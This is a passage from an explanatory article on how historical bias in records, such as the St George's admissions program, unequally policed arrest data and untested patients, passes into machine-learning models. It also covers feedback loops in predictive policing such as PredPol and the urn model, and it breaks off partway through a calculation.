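# How historical biases in data pass into machine-learning models

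## What it means for a dataset to carry a historical bias

In machine learning, a programmer supplies records of past cases instead of writing out rules, and an algorithm finds patterns in the records that it can apply to new cases. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use programs built this way to estimate who will repay a loan, reoffend, fall ill or do well in a job. If the people and institutions that produced the records treated some groups worse than others, that treatment can affect the data. This effect is a historical bias. A common belief, summed up in the slogan "bias in, bias out", is that a program that learns from biased records will repeat the bias.

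St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early and well-documented case. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its 2,500 yearly applicants without an interview, while about 70 percent of those it interviewed received offers, so the initial screening strongly affected an applicant's chances. Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote rules that imitated them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

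The national application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across an administrator entering applications and asked him to try one candidate under two descriptions. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the candidate scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. High scores counted against applicants, so the candidate would have been interviewed as a white man and rejected as a non-white woman. The 18-point gap fits investigators' later findings that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, as IEEE Spectrum reports, and that being female added three on average.

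Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that, four days after the report came out, the government told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

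Lowry and Macpherson insist that the program added no prejudice and only reproduced the selectors' own. That is probably right, since Franglen took the rules from past admissions, but the program's match with the panel is not enough to prove it. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3 percent, so a program could agree closely with the panel overall and still treat those applicants somewhat more harshly or more kindly than the panel had. St George's was not an unusually closed school. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, which made Lowry and Macpherson worry about what was happening elsewhere. St George's differed in having a written record of its selectors' habits, in the form of a program that assigned points.

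### Features, labels and training

Franglen worked out his rules by hand, a step that machine learning automates. A *feature* is a piece of information about a case that the model uses to make its prediction, such as an exam grade or a place of birth. A *label* is the answer attached to each past case, which the model learns to predict. At St George's, the panel's grading served as the label. The *model* is a formula that turns features into a score using adjustable numbers called weights. *Training* means adjusting the weights until the scores are as close as possible to the labels. *Prediction* means applying the trained model to a new case whose label is not yet known.

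Suppose 200 past applicants had identical grades, and a panel interviewed 40 of the 100 with European names and 20 of the 100 without. A model that has grades and names as its features will fit these labels best if it predicts a 40 percent chance of interview for the first group and a 20 percent chance for the second. Training will move the model's weights towards those predictions, whether or not anyone intends it. Deleting a column for race doesn't help much, because other features often reveal the same information, as surnames did at St George's.

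The *true outcome* is the fact of interest, such as ability, illness or offending, whether or not anyone recorded it. For an applicant, it is whether they would make a good doctor. The model is trained only on the label, not on the true outcome. If the label differs from the true outcome by different amounts for different groups, the data have *label bias*.

A score affects people only when somebody acts on it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the usual method, a threshold rule, in which a decision-maker picks a cut-off and takes the action, such as detaining a defendant or refusing a loan, for everyone whose estimated risk reaches it.

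### From behaviour to a new record

Bias can enter at each of the several steps between a person's life and a decision about that person. The table lists these steps in order.

| Step | At St George's | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour or quality | An applicant's aptitude for medicine | Past injustice makes groups really differ, for example in schooling or health |
| Record | Application forms and the panel's files | Someone watches one group more closely than another (*unequal monitoring*), or writes about it in stereotypes |
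| Label | The panel's grading | A prejudiced judge supplies the answer; a handy quantity replaces the true outcome (*proxy label*); or outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker picked (*selective labels*) |
| Model | The program's rules and points | Training exaggerates a pattern in the data (*bias amplification*), or has too few examples of a small group to learn from |
| Prediction | A score of 19 or 37 | A feature means one thing in one group and something else in another, so a single formula misjudges one of them |
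| Decision | Interview or rejection | A cut-off turns a modest gap in scores into a large gap in what happens to people (*disparate outcome*) |
| New record | The next year's files | The model's own choices become training data for its successor (*feedback loop*) |

The last row of the table leads back to the second. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) also treats the process as a cycle, in which decisions made with a model change the world that later data describe. Historical bias in the strict sense belongs to the first three rows, which cover what happens before anyone trains a model. Amazon's recruitment tool is a later example of prejudiced labels than St George's. It penalised women, as Abeba Birhane notes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For a language model, the record is text that people wrote, and the label is the next word.

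In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of biased labels with those of having too few examples of a minority, which public discussion often blames instead. They used five tabular datasets about people or communities and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept the group but changed a share of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and checked how the resulting models treated each group. Removing people did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, while changing labels did more, especially when other features revealed group membership.

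The test sets were free of the bias that the experimenters had added, but not of any bias already in the data. One dataset holds reoffending records, and police attention had shaped such records long before the experiment. The result still makes sense, because a model with few examples of a group can use what it learned from other groups, whereas a model trained on wrong labels for a group learns something false about it.

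### An unequal world and a distorted record

The same lopsided pattern in a dataset can come from skewed measurement or from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls "accurate data about an unjust world". Writing about criminal justice in the Yale Law Journal, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019) draws a similar distinction between distortion in the data and a disparity in the event itself.

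The world is unequal when the true outcome is more common in one group than in another. A record is distorted when two people with the *same* true outcome have different chances of receiving a given label because they belong to different groups. Either can occur with or without the other.

Some arithmetic explains why they are so hard to tell apart. Call the share of true events that enter the record the *detection rate*. If the record contains no false entries, then

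recorded rate = true rate × detection rate.

Suppose a file lists some event for 10 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B. The record may be complete, and these may be the true rates. Or the true rate may be 20 percent in both groups, with the record capturing half the cases in A and a quarter of those in B. Either history would produce the same file, and a model trained on it would assign A twice the risk of B. A million more rows collected in the same way would only make the estimate of that ratio more precise. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry*, a review of Mayson's article, describes an algorithm that "holds a mirror to the past", an image that does not distinguish past conduct from the way it was recorded.

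If poverty has given one neighbourhood a diabetes rate of 12 percent while a richer one has 6 percent, and a clinic tests everybody in both, the clinic's record will be accurate. A model trained on that record will correctly predict twice the rate of diabetes in the poorer neighbourhood.

If 10 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods use an illegal drug, and police arrest one in five users in the first and one in ten in the second, the arrest rates will be 2 percent and 1 percent. A model trained on these arrests would predict arrests correctly, but treating its predictions as estimates of drug use would make use seem twice as common in the first neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel give minor drug offences as a standard example of label bias, because Black and white Americans who commit the same low-level offence often face different chances of arrest.

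Suppose an engineer distrusts two-to-one ratios and forces the predictions for both neighbourhoods to be equal. This removes an error from the drug-use predictions, but it makes the diabetes model understate illness among the poor, so a clinic that relies on it will send its nurses to the wrong places. A distorted record calls for a better measurement, such as a survey that does not depend on the police or a label less sensitive to their attention. Practitioners often switch to arrests for violent offences for this reason, though Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that the problem has no easy solution, since arrests and convictions are usually all there is to observe. When the world itself is unequal, the measurement needs no repair, but people can change the poverty or how they use the prediction.

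Accurate predictions can do harm. An estimate of high diabetes risk might bring a patient a free check-up or a higher insurance premium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bank whose model has no access to race but scores the average Black applicant lower, because the average Black American has less wealth and income. If past discrimination produced that gap, a bank that acts on the score may compound the injustice. The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that this gives the bank a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. Correcting the dataset would not resolve this objection, because it concerns how the bank uses accurate information.

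Real datasets tend to mix the two, and distortion can also hide an inequality. Ceccon and colleagues point out that underdiagnosis affects medical data and that vulnerable people face barriers to getting care. If residents of the poorer neighbourhood seldom saw a doctor, the clinic's files might show equal rates of diabetes even if the true rates differed twofold.

Which of these situations describes St George's depends on what the label was for. The gradings were a faultless record of what the panel thought, but they were a distorted measure of who deserved an interview because they gave weight to a surname. Clearing, the late round in which British universities fill remaining places once exam results are known, provides a partial outside check. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37 percent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, against 11 percent of Caucasian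 ones. Many of these students had evidently got the grades after the first sift had passed them over. Their arrival kept the student body looking diverse, which is Younge's explanation of why the school did not recognise that it had a problem. Some staff did have worries. Collier writes that William Evans, a junior administrator, raised the program's discrimination internally in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

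### Three ways to compare groups

Three measures recur in arguments about whether a model treats groups alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel define all of them formally, and in words they come to this:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model nevertheless flags as having it.
- *Calibration* means that among people with the same score, the same proportion in every group turn out to have the outcome.
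- *Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, means that the decision picks out the same share of each group.

An auditor needs to know who had the outcome to compute either of the first two measures, but usually has only the label. The drug model above would pass a calibration test against arrest records even though it was wrong about drug use. Checking for equal selection rates requires no label, but the accurate diabetes model would fail that test.

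### The argument behind the slogan

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), an economics paper that examines the slogan, describes the fear behind it: if human decision-makers who discriminate against a group generate the training data, the algorithm will reflect their bias. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People or institutions that treated a group worse produced the records on which a model trains.
2. Because of that treatment, the labels make the group look worse than its true outcomes would.
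3. Training fits the model to the labels, so the model reproduces the gap between groups that they contain.
4. The model carries the gap over to new people, at roughly the size it had in the data.
5. Whoever decides by the model's predictions therefore treats the group worse.

The more biased the people who produced the data were against a group, the worse the model will treat that group.

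## Unequal monitoring: when the record measures attention as well as behaviour

In the second step of that argument, past treatment makes a group's labels look worse than its true outcomes. This can happen without anyone falsifying records or acting out of malice. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, they will detect a larger share of the offences there. The recorded rate, which is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, will then be higher in that district even if people in both districts offend at the same rate.

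Suppose 10 percent of residents in each of two districts, Northside and Southside, commit an offence in a given year. Police detect 30 percent of the offenders in Northside and 10 percent in Southside, so the recorded rates are 3 percent and 1 percent. A model trained on these records will learn a threefold difference in risk that does not exist.

Dividing one district's equation by the other's shows what does the damage:

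recorded ratio = true ratio × detection ratio.

If police missed 90 percent of offenders in both districts, the model would underestimate everyone's risk tenfold but would still compare the districts correctly. Only a difference in detection distorts the comparison. Such a difference can also hide a real gap. If 5 percent of residents offended in Northside and 15 percent in Southside, but police detected 30 percent of offenders in Northside and 10 percent in Southside, the recorded rate would be 1.5 percent in both.

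Unequal monitoring affects features as well as labels. Risk scores for defendants often count previous arrests. If each offence carries a 30 percent chance of arrest in Northside and a 10 percent chance in Southside, three arrests correspond to about ten offences in Northside and about thirty in Southside. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) conclude in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that, of two people with identical arrest records, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, as long as neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. A model trained on arrests and given the neighbourhood ranks that person as the higher risk, because they are more likely to be arrested again. The researchers therefore advise withholding the neighbourhood from the model in some cases.

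The argument so far is only arithmetic. To show that detection rates differ in practice, a researcher needs a measure of behaviour that does not come from the police, because police seldom record the offences they let pass.

### Drug arrests in Seattle

In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (2004), the sociologist Katherine Beckett compared the city's arrest files with what drug users reported about their suppliers. She counted 2,146 arrests for delivering heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy between January 1999 and April 2001, all from planned operations such as undercover purchases and search warrants. Black people made up 64.2 percent of those arrested and about 8 percent of the city's population. A survey at Seattle's needle exchanges, where people who inject drugs swap used needles for clean ones, asked 553 clients about the race of whoever had supplied them. Of the heroin,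 cocaine and methamphetamine deliveries they described, 14.5 percent came from a Black supplier.

The gap between 64.2 and 14.5 percent exaggerates the difference in detection, because the two figures cover different mixes of drugs. About 74 percent of the arrests involved crack cocaine, but the survey reached crack users only if they also visited a needle exchange. The comparison is fairer for heroin, where Black suppliers accounted for 7.5 percent of deliveries and 16 percent of arrests, and white suppliers for 55.1 percent of deliveries and 44.9 percent of arrests. Relative to deliveries, Black heroin suppliers were arrested about 2.6 times as often as white ones (Beckett gives 2.8). Fewer than half of the clients completed the survey, and Black clients did so less often than white clients, but adjusting for this raised the estimated Black share of deliveries by only about 0.2 percentage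 points.

Much of the overall racial disparity came from the police focus on crack. Crack accounted for roughly a third of Seattle's outdoor drug deals but about three-quarters of the arrests, and 79 percent of the people arrested for delivering it were Black. In *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006) also attribute the disparity to the priority police gave to outdoor dealing and their concentration in racially mixed parts of the city. They found that neither crime rates nor calls to the police explained these choices. Detection rates can therefore differ between groups because a department pursues one drug harder than another, even if its officers treat everyone they meet alike.

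A second report, also titled *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2008), found that the pattern had persisted. In four sample months of 2005 and 2006, 67 percent of those arrested for delivering drugs were Black. Observers who spent 30 hours watching the downtown drug market in 2007 identified a third of the people delivering drugs as Black and half as white. Beckett estimated that Black people delivering drugs downtown were 13.6 times as likely to be arrested as white people doing the same there.

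Public defenders commissioned both reports for use in litigation, the second with the American Civil Liberties Union. Other criminologists have disputed the conclusion. Michael Smith and co-authors reanalysed Seattle's drug arrests, using residents' calls to the police about drugs to measure where dealing took place. According to *Michael Smith*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of that research, Black people were about 1.5 times less likely to be arrested than white people across the city, and downtown the two groups' rates were nearly identical.

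The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the arrests with. Calls record only what residents notice and choose to report, so they have their own detection rate. Beckett had already rejected them as a guide to who deals drugs, citing research in which people perceived more crime in neighbourhoods with more young Black men, even after the researchers controlled for actual crime rates. In one Seattle case, callers reported a large group of Black teenagers smoking crack, and officers found a few youths, some smoking cigarettes. If callers overreport Black suspects, a police force that follows the calls will look even-handed when its arrests are compared with those calls. The needle-exchange survey has a different weakness, since it provides little information about the crack trade, which produced most of the arrests. The heroin figures have neither problem, so they are the hardest part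 of Beckett's case to dismiss, though they show a much smaller disparity than the headline figures.

### Speeding tickets and measured speeds

Speeding is easier to study than drug dealing because phones and other devices can log a car's speed whether or not an officer is watching. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) used such logs from 270,000 drivers and about 25 million trips in ten American cities. For each police beat, the area that a patrol covers, it estimated the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. It compared these estimates with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

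How much people sped had almost nothing to do with who lived in a beat: the correlation with the share of non-white residents was 0.04. Stops were another matter. In simplified form, their statistical model is

expected stops = driving time × e^(β × non-white share) × adjustments for speeding, city and year.

A positive β means that beats with more non-white residents get more stops than the driving there would explain. β averaged 0.34 over the ten cities. Moving from a beat that is 25 percent non-white to one that is 75 percent non-white therefore multiplies the stops by e^(0.34 × 0.5), or about 1.19, which is close to the 20 percent difference Cai and colleagues report.

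The cities varied widely around this average. In Mesa, Arizona, β was 2.16, so the same move nearly triples the number of stops. In Houston it was −1.18, so the move cuts stops almost by half, and mostly white neighbourhoods received the extra attention. Houston's result is shaky, since it disappeared when the researchers fitted a different kind of model. A plausible explanation for the variation is that enforcement was concentrated in a few places. In every city, areas housing a tenth of the population contained between 56 and 76 percent of the speeding stops, so a decision about where to park a few patrol cars can skew a whole city's records towards one group or another. The researchers stress that this does not show that anyone meant to discriminate.

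The drivers in the sample may have been more careful than most, but a second source of speed data showed a similar pattern, with a somewhat larger average gap. The comparison is weaker on dates, because the speeds come from 2019 and early 2020, while the Mesa stops, for example, date from 2014 to 2016. It therefore assumes that where people sped had not changed much.

Differences between places may not show whether officers also treat individuals differently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) addresses this with 19.3 million location readings from 222,838 rideshare drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The University of Michigan's Ford School notes that the estimate rests on only about 1,400 tickets.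 The subjects also drove for Lyft, which gives them a reason to obey the law. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), Xu, Smart and colleagues found that tickets from speed cameras matched the racial mix of the people using a road more closely than police stops did. A camera applies the same rule to every passing car, but people still decide which roads get cameras.

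### Records left by unlawful policing

So far the equation has assumed that everyone in the record did what it says. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, describe police departments where this was untrue. In New York, officers planted drugs on innocent people or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. Some commanders also went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept the count of serious crimes down. Allowing for false entries adds a term:

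recorded rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-entry rate.

Suppose 1 percent of a district's residents offend, police detect 30 percent of them, and police wrongly record 0.5 percent of the other residents as offenders. The record then includes 0.3 percent of residents who offended and about 0.5 percent who did not, so most of the people on file are innocent. When an offence is rare, even a low rate of fabrication can produce more false records than true ones, because there are many more innocent people to accuse.

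Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Richardson and colleagues examined thirteen places that developed or used it while their police were under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal conduct. They concluded that in nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the software. In Chicago, such data went straight into the city's predictive system. They had less direct evidence for New Orleans but judged the risk of this extremely high. In Maricopa County, Arizona, police disclosed too little about their systems for anyone to assess the risk properly. Mesa, which had the most lopsided speeding enforcement in the study by Cai and colleagues, is in that county, and its police used a forecasting product called PredPol.

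This is evidence that tainted data could reach the models, but it does not measure how much the predictions changed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation by Jeffrey Brantingham that gives some idea of scale. Brantingham removed between 2 and 20 percent of crimes from a dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and in other runs added crimes in the same proportions. Removing crimes shifted the model's estimates noticeably only when the share was substantial, while adding 10 percent was enough to shift them. A little tampering may therefore have little effect, but the practices that Richardson and colleagues describe went on for years. Courts ordered departments to change their conduct but paid little attention to the data that the old conduct had produced.

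### Crimes that victims report

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the makers of PredPol, a predictive policing product, say they use neither arrests nor drug offences. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, says its crime data come from victims. If these claims are true, Lum and Isaac's simulation of policing in Oakland, which used drug arrests, tested data that these products do not use. Of the crimes that are reported, victims and witnesses report about 80 percent and police at the scene about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

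Victims' reports are incomplete too, and they pass through two filters. Somebody has to tell the police, and the police have to enter the complaint in their files, so

detection rate = reporting rate × recording rate.

If people in a district report half of all crimes and police record 60 percent of those reports, the district has the same 30 percent detection rate as Northside. The 2024 paper gives Kensington as an example of both filters. Middle-class residents tended to report crimes and have their complaints accepted. Police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all.

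Akpinar and colleagues tested how such differences affect crime forecasts. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents in all 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and, if so, whether they told the police. Most such surveys, including the American one, do not publish figures for individual neighbourhoods.

The researchers generated artificial crimes with the type of model that PredPol has described in print. In this model, adapted from earthquake science, each place has a steady background rate of crime, and each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The researchers removed some of the artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, which left a set of "true" crimes, and then removed more to match the district's rate of reporting. They gave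 a forecasting model only the reported crimes. This model belonged to the same family as the one that had generated the data, which gave it the best possible chance of forecasting correctly, so any serious error would come from the missing reports.

Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. Semsar and colleagues note that a much simpler model, which averaged past crime counts, had the same fault. A small example shows why. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries and victims report 20 percent of them, while another has 60 and victims report half. The police hear of 20 burglaries in the first district and 30 in the second, so a force with one patrol to spare will send it to the second, even though the first has more burglaries.

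In one study that Akpinar and colleagues review, people reported 44 percent of assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black, against 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Victims who are older, female or injured also report more often. The research they review does not support the assumption that under-reporting in the United States mainly deprives Black neighbourhoods of protection, and it does not show how a particular city's record is skewed. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes finding suspicious records by comparing each area with similar ones, but cautions that a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

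### Patients whom nobody tested

Hospitals produce the same kind of record when they treat the absence of a diagnosis as a sign of health. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call this *disparate censorship*. Developers of models that predict sepsis and other conditions have often labelled patients without a laboratory result as not having the disease. For each patient, the recorded label is then

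recorded label = true label × tested,

where the true label is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and "tested" is 1 or 0 depending on whether a doctor ordered the test. A sick patient without a test gets a label of 0, the same as a healthy one. Across a whole group this becomes the detection-rate equation again, with detection meaning the share of sick patients who had the test.

Chang and Wiens give the example of heart disease, which doctors underdiagnose in women because they test them too seldom. Suppose 10 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in a hospital have the disease, and doctors test 60 percent of the sick men but 40 percent of the sick women. The recorded rates will be 6 percent for men and 4 percent for women. A model trained on these records will rate women as lower risks than equally ill men and may recommend fewer tests for women.

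In medicine, people who receive less attention may go without treatment, whereas offenders whom the police overlook avoid a penalty. Medical records usually show who had a test, so a developer can tell a negative result from a missing one, but police files do not record the people nobody was watching. Training only on tested patients only partly solves the problem, because it discards much of the data and the patients whom doctors chose to test may differ from the rest.

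### Serious violence

The evidence of unequal detection is strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug deals and speeding. A defender of crime data can fairly object that robbery is different, because the victim has a reason to call the police wherever the patrol cars are.

Victim surveys offer a check on police records because they cover crimes whether or not the victim told the police. In the American figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite, police hear of 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults, but only 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and other sexual assaults. Low reporting rates distort comparisons between groups only if the rates differ between those groups. The research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods reported simple assaults at a different rate from people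 elsewhere, but found no such link for robbery or aggravated assault.

To make an arrest, the police must also identify a suspect. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared the race of people arrested in 2018 with the race of offenders as described by victims in its survey. For serious non-fatal violence (rape and sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault combined), it found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence against a large national racial bias in arrests for these crimes. It is weaker evidence about any one city, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in a national total, as those in Mesa and Houston partly do in the average for speeding. It is also weak evidence about sexual assault alone, because few victims report it to the police.

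The size of the problem therefore depends on which offences the label includes. Suppose that in both Northside and Southside 2 percent of residents commit a robbery and a different 10 percent sell drugs. Police arrest half of the robbers in each district, but 30 percent of the drug sellers in Northside and 10 percent in Southside. They therefore arrest 1 percent of residents for robbery in both places, which is a fair comparison, but 4 percent of residents for any offence in Northside and 2 percent in Southside. Rearrest for any offence is a common label in criminal justice and featured in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. Counting only robbery arrests would remove the false gap between these two districts, but it would also discard three-quarters of the recorded cases in Northside and half of those in Southside, leaving much less data for training the model.

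## Feedback loops: when predictions decide where to look next

In the examples so far, the police had finished collecting their records before anyone trained a model on them. Once a department sends patrols where a model forecasts crime, the forecasts affect which offences officers see. Those offences become data for the next forecast, creating a feedback loop. (Developers create a similar loop when they train a language model on text that earlier models wrote.) Critics of predictive policing fear a runaway loop, in which a slight difference between two districts grows until nearly all the patrols go to one of them.

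The strength of a feedback loop depends heavily on how incidents enter the record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates *discovered incidents*, which officers find by being present, from *reported incidents*, which residents bring to the police. Parking a patrol car near a drug market can raise the number of drug deals on file, but it does not make more householders notice that they have been burgled.

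### How PredPol forecast crime

PredPol was one of the first products of this kind and reportedly the most widely used, according to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it, and it went on sale in 2011. The program divides a city into squares about 150 metres across and estimates how often crimes will occur in each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula for its aftershock model, the type that the Bogotá study also used. For square n at time t, it is

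λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier crimes in the square and tᵢ is the time of each one. The symbols have these meanings:

- λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in the square, for example in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the square's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of records.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off directly.
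- ω controls how fast this extra risk fades. The larger it is, the sooner the square returns to its background rate.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly doubles the predicted rate. After 30 days the same burglary adds only 0.001.

The program finds μ, θ and ω by repeating two steps until the three numbers stop changing. It estimates how likely each past crime was to be an aftershock of an earlier one, then uses those probabilities to update the numbers. In Los Angeles, it did this every morning, then ranked the squares and put the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol when they had time.

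The map changed slowly because the background rate reflects a whole year. In one Los Angeles police division, 97 percent of the squares on a given day's map appeared again the next day, and 62 percent were still there 30 days later. For maps that human analysts drew, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. Officers who followed the program's map would therefore return to the same blocks for weeks, which is a condition for a feedback loop. The formula also has no term for where the police have been. A crime that an officer finds while following the map, if it enters the data, raises the square's predicted rate as much as one that a resident phoned in.

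### Drug crime in Oakland

Because the formula was public, outsiders could test it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran it on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. They mostly call these offences arrests, but the data also included drug incidents that led to no arrest, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*.

To estimate drug use independently of the police, the researchers combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many police-recorded drug offences as places outside them.

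Lum and Isaac then used the program to make a forecast for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged the areas that already dominated the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. This is the study's best-known result, but it reflects unequal monitoring in the original records rather than feedback, because the forecasts did not alter the data.

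In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the program sent patrols, then gave the program the enlarged record the next day. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. The simulation shows how the formula responds if patrols find more crime, but not whether they do, since the researchers chose the 20 percent themselves.

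PredPol's stated policy was to exclude drug offences. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, says in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that this was because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The policy was sensible, but the company did not follow it everywhere. The Markup later found nearly 9,600 PredPol forecasts of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey.

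### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign and colleagues replaced PredPol's formula with a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every incident on file in A and a black ball for every incident in B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back, so a district with 60 percent of the recorded incidents has a 60 percent chance of getting the officer. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

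The model assumes, in the police's favor, that a visit turns up crime at the district's true rate, so the detection rate is the same in both districts. The goal is only to match patrols to crime, so a district with 60 percent of the crime should get 60 percent of the patrols.

Suppose a visit to either district has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime, but the urn starts with 30 red balls for district A and 10 black ones for the other district. The officer visits A three times as often, so about three-quarters of the new balls are red, the same proportion as at the start. The split stays the same on average but varies by chance from run to run. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With 30 and 10, that share averages 75 percent, and about two-thirds of runs settle within seven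 percentage points of it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A is equally likely to end up with any share from 0 to 100 percent.

The correct answer, an even split, has no influence on this process. An officer who chose a district by coin toss each morning would eventually learn that the districts were alike, but one who follows the urn never will. When the true rates are equal, the loop preserves the original imbalance on average rather than exaggerating it.

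Now let the rates differ slightly, at 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. If x is A's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

When x is 50 percent, this chance is 47.6 percent. It is below x whenever x is between 0 and 100 percent, so A's share tends to fall and approaches zero. B ends up with all the patrols, although it has only 52.4 percent of the crime.

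This result, the most quoted from the urn model, describes an infinitely long run. By the time A's count has doubled, B's has multiplied by only about 2.14. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the urn would typically hold about 14,000 balls before B's share reached 60 percent, and more than three trillion before it reached 90 percent, which is more incidents than any police department will ever record. Larger differences in crime rates produce faster change. Dropping old records, as PredPol did after a year, also speeds up the change because recent patrols then account for more of the data.

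### How much do residents' reports help?

The researchers applied the urn to the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. They used the estimates of drug use to put the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, respectively. The first district should therefore get 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent, of the patrols. When only discovered incidents went into the urn, the simulations ended up sending 100 percent of the patrols to that district.

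Reported incidents change the outcome, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is in their district. Suppose discovered and reported incidents each get half the weight. On a day when the officer visits the first district, the urn gains 3.69 balls for it on average, half of them from discoveries and half from reports. The second district gains only its reports, which are worth half of 2.82, or 1.41. On a day when the officer visits the second district, the second gains 2.82 and the first gains 1.845. If the first district gets a share x of the visits, the average daily gains are

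first district: 3.69x + 1.845(1 − x) = 1.845(1 + x)

second district: 1.41x + 2.82(1 − x) = 1.41(2 − x).

The patrols settle down when the first district's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

x = 1.845(1 + x) / [1.845(1 + x) + 1.41(2 − x)].

Multiplying out gives 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.599, so 59.9 percent of patrols go to the first district, 3.2 percentage points too many. Ensign and colleagues also offer a shortcut formula, but it is too rough here and gives 65.4 percent.

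The same calculation works for other weights:

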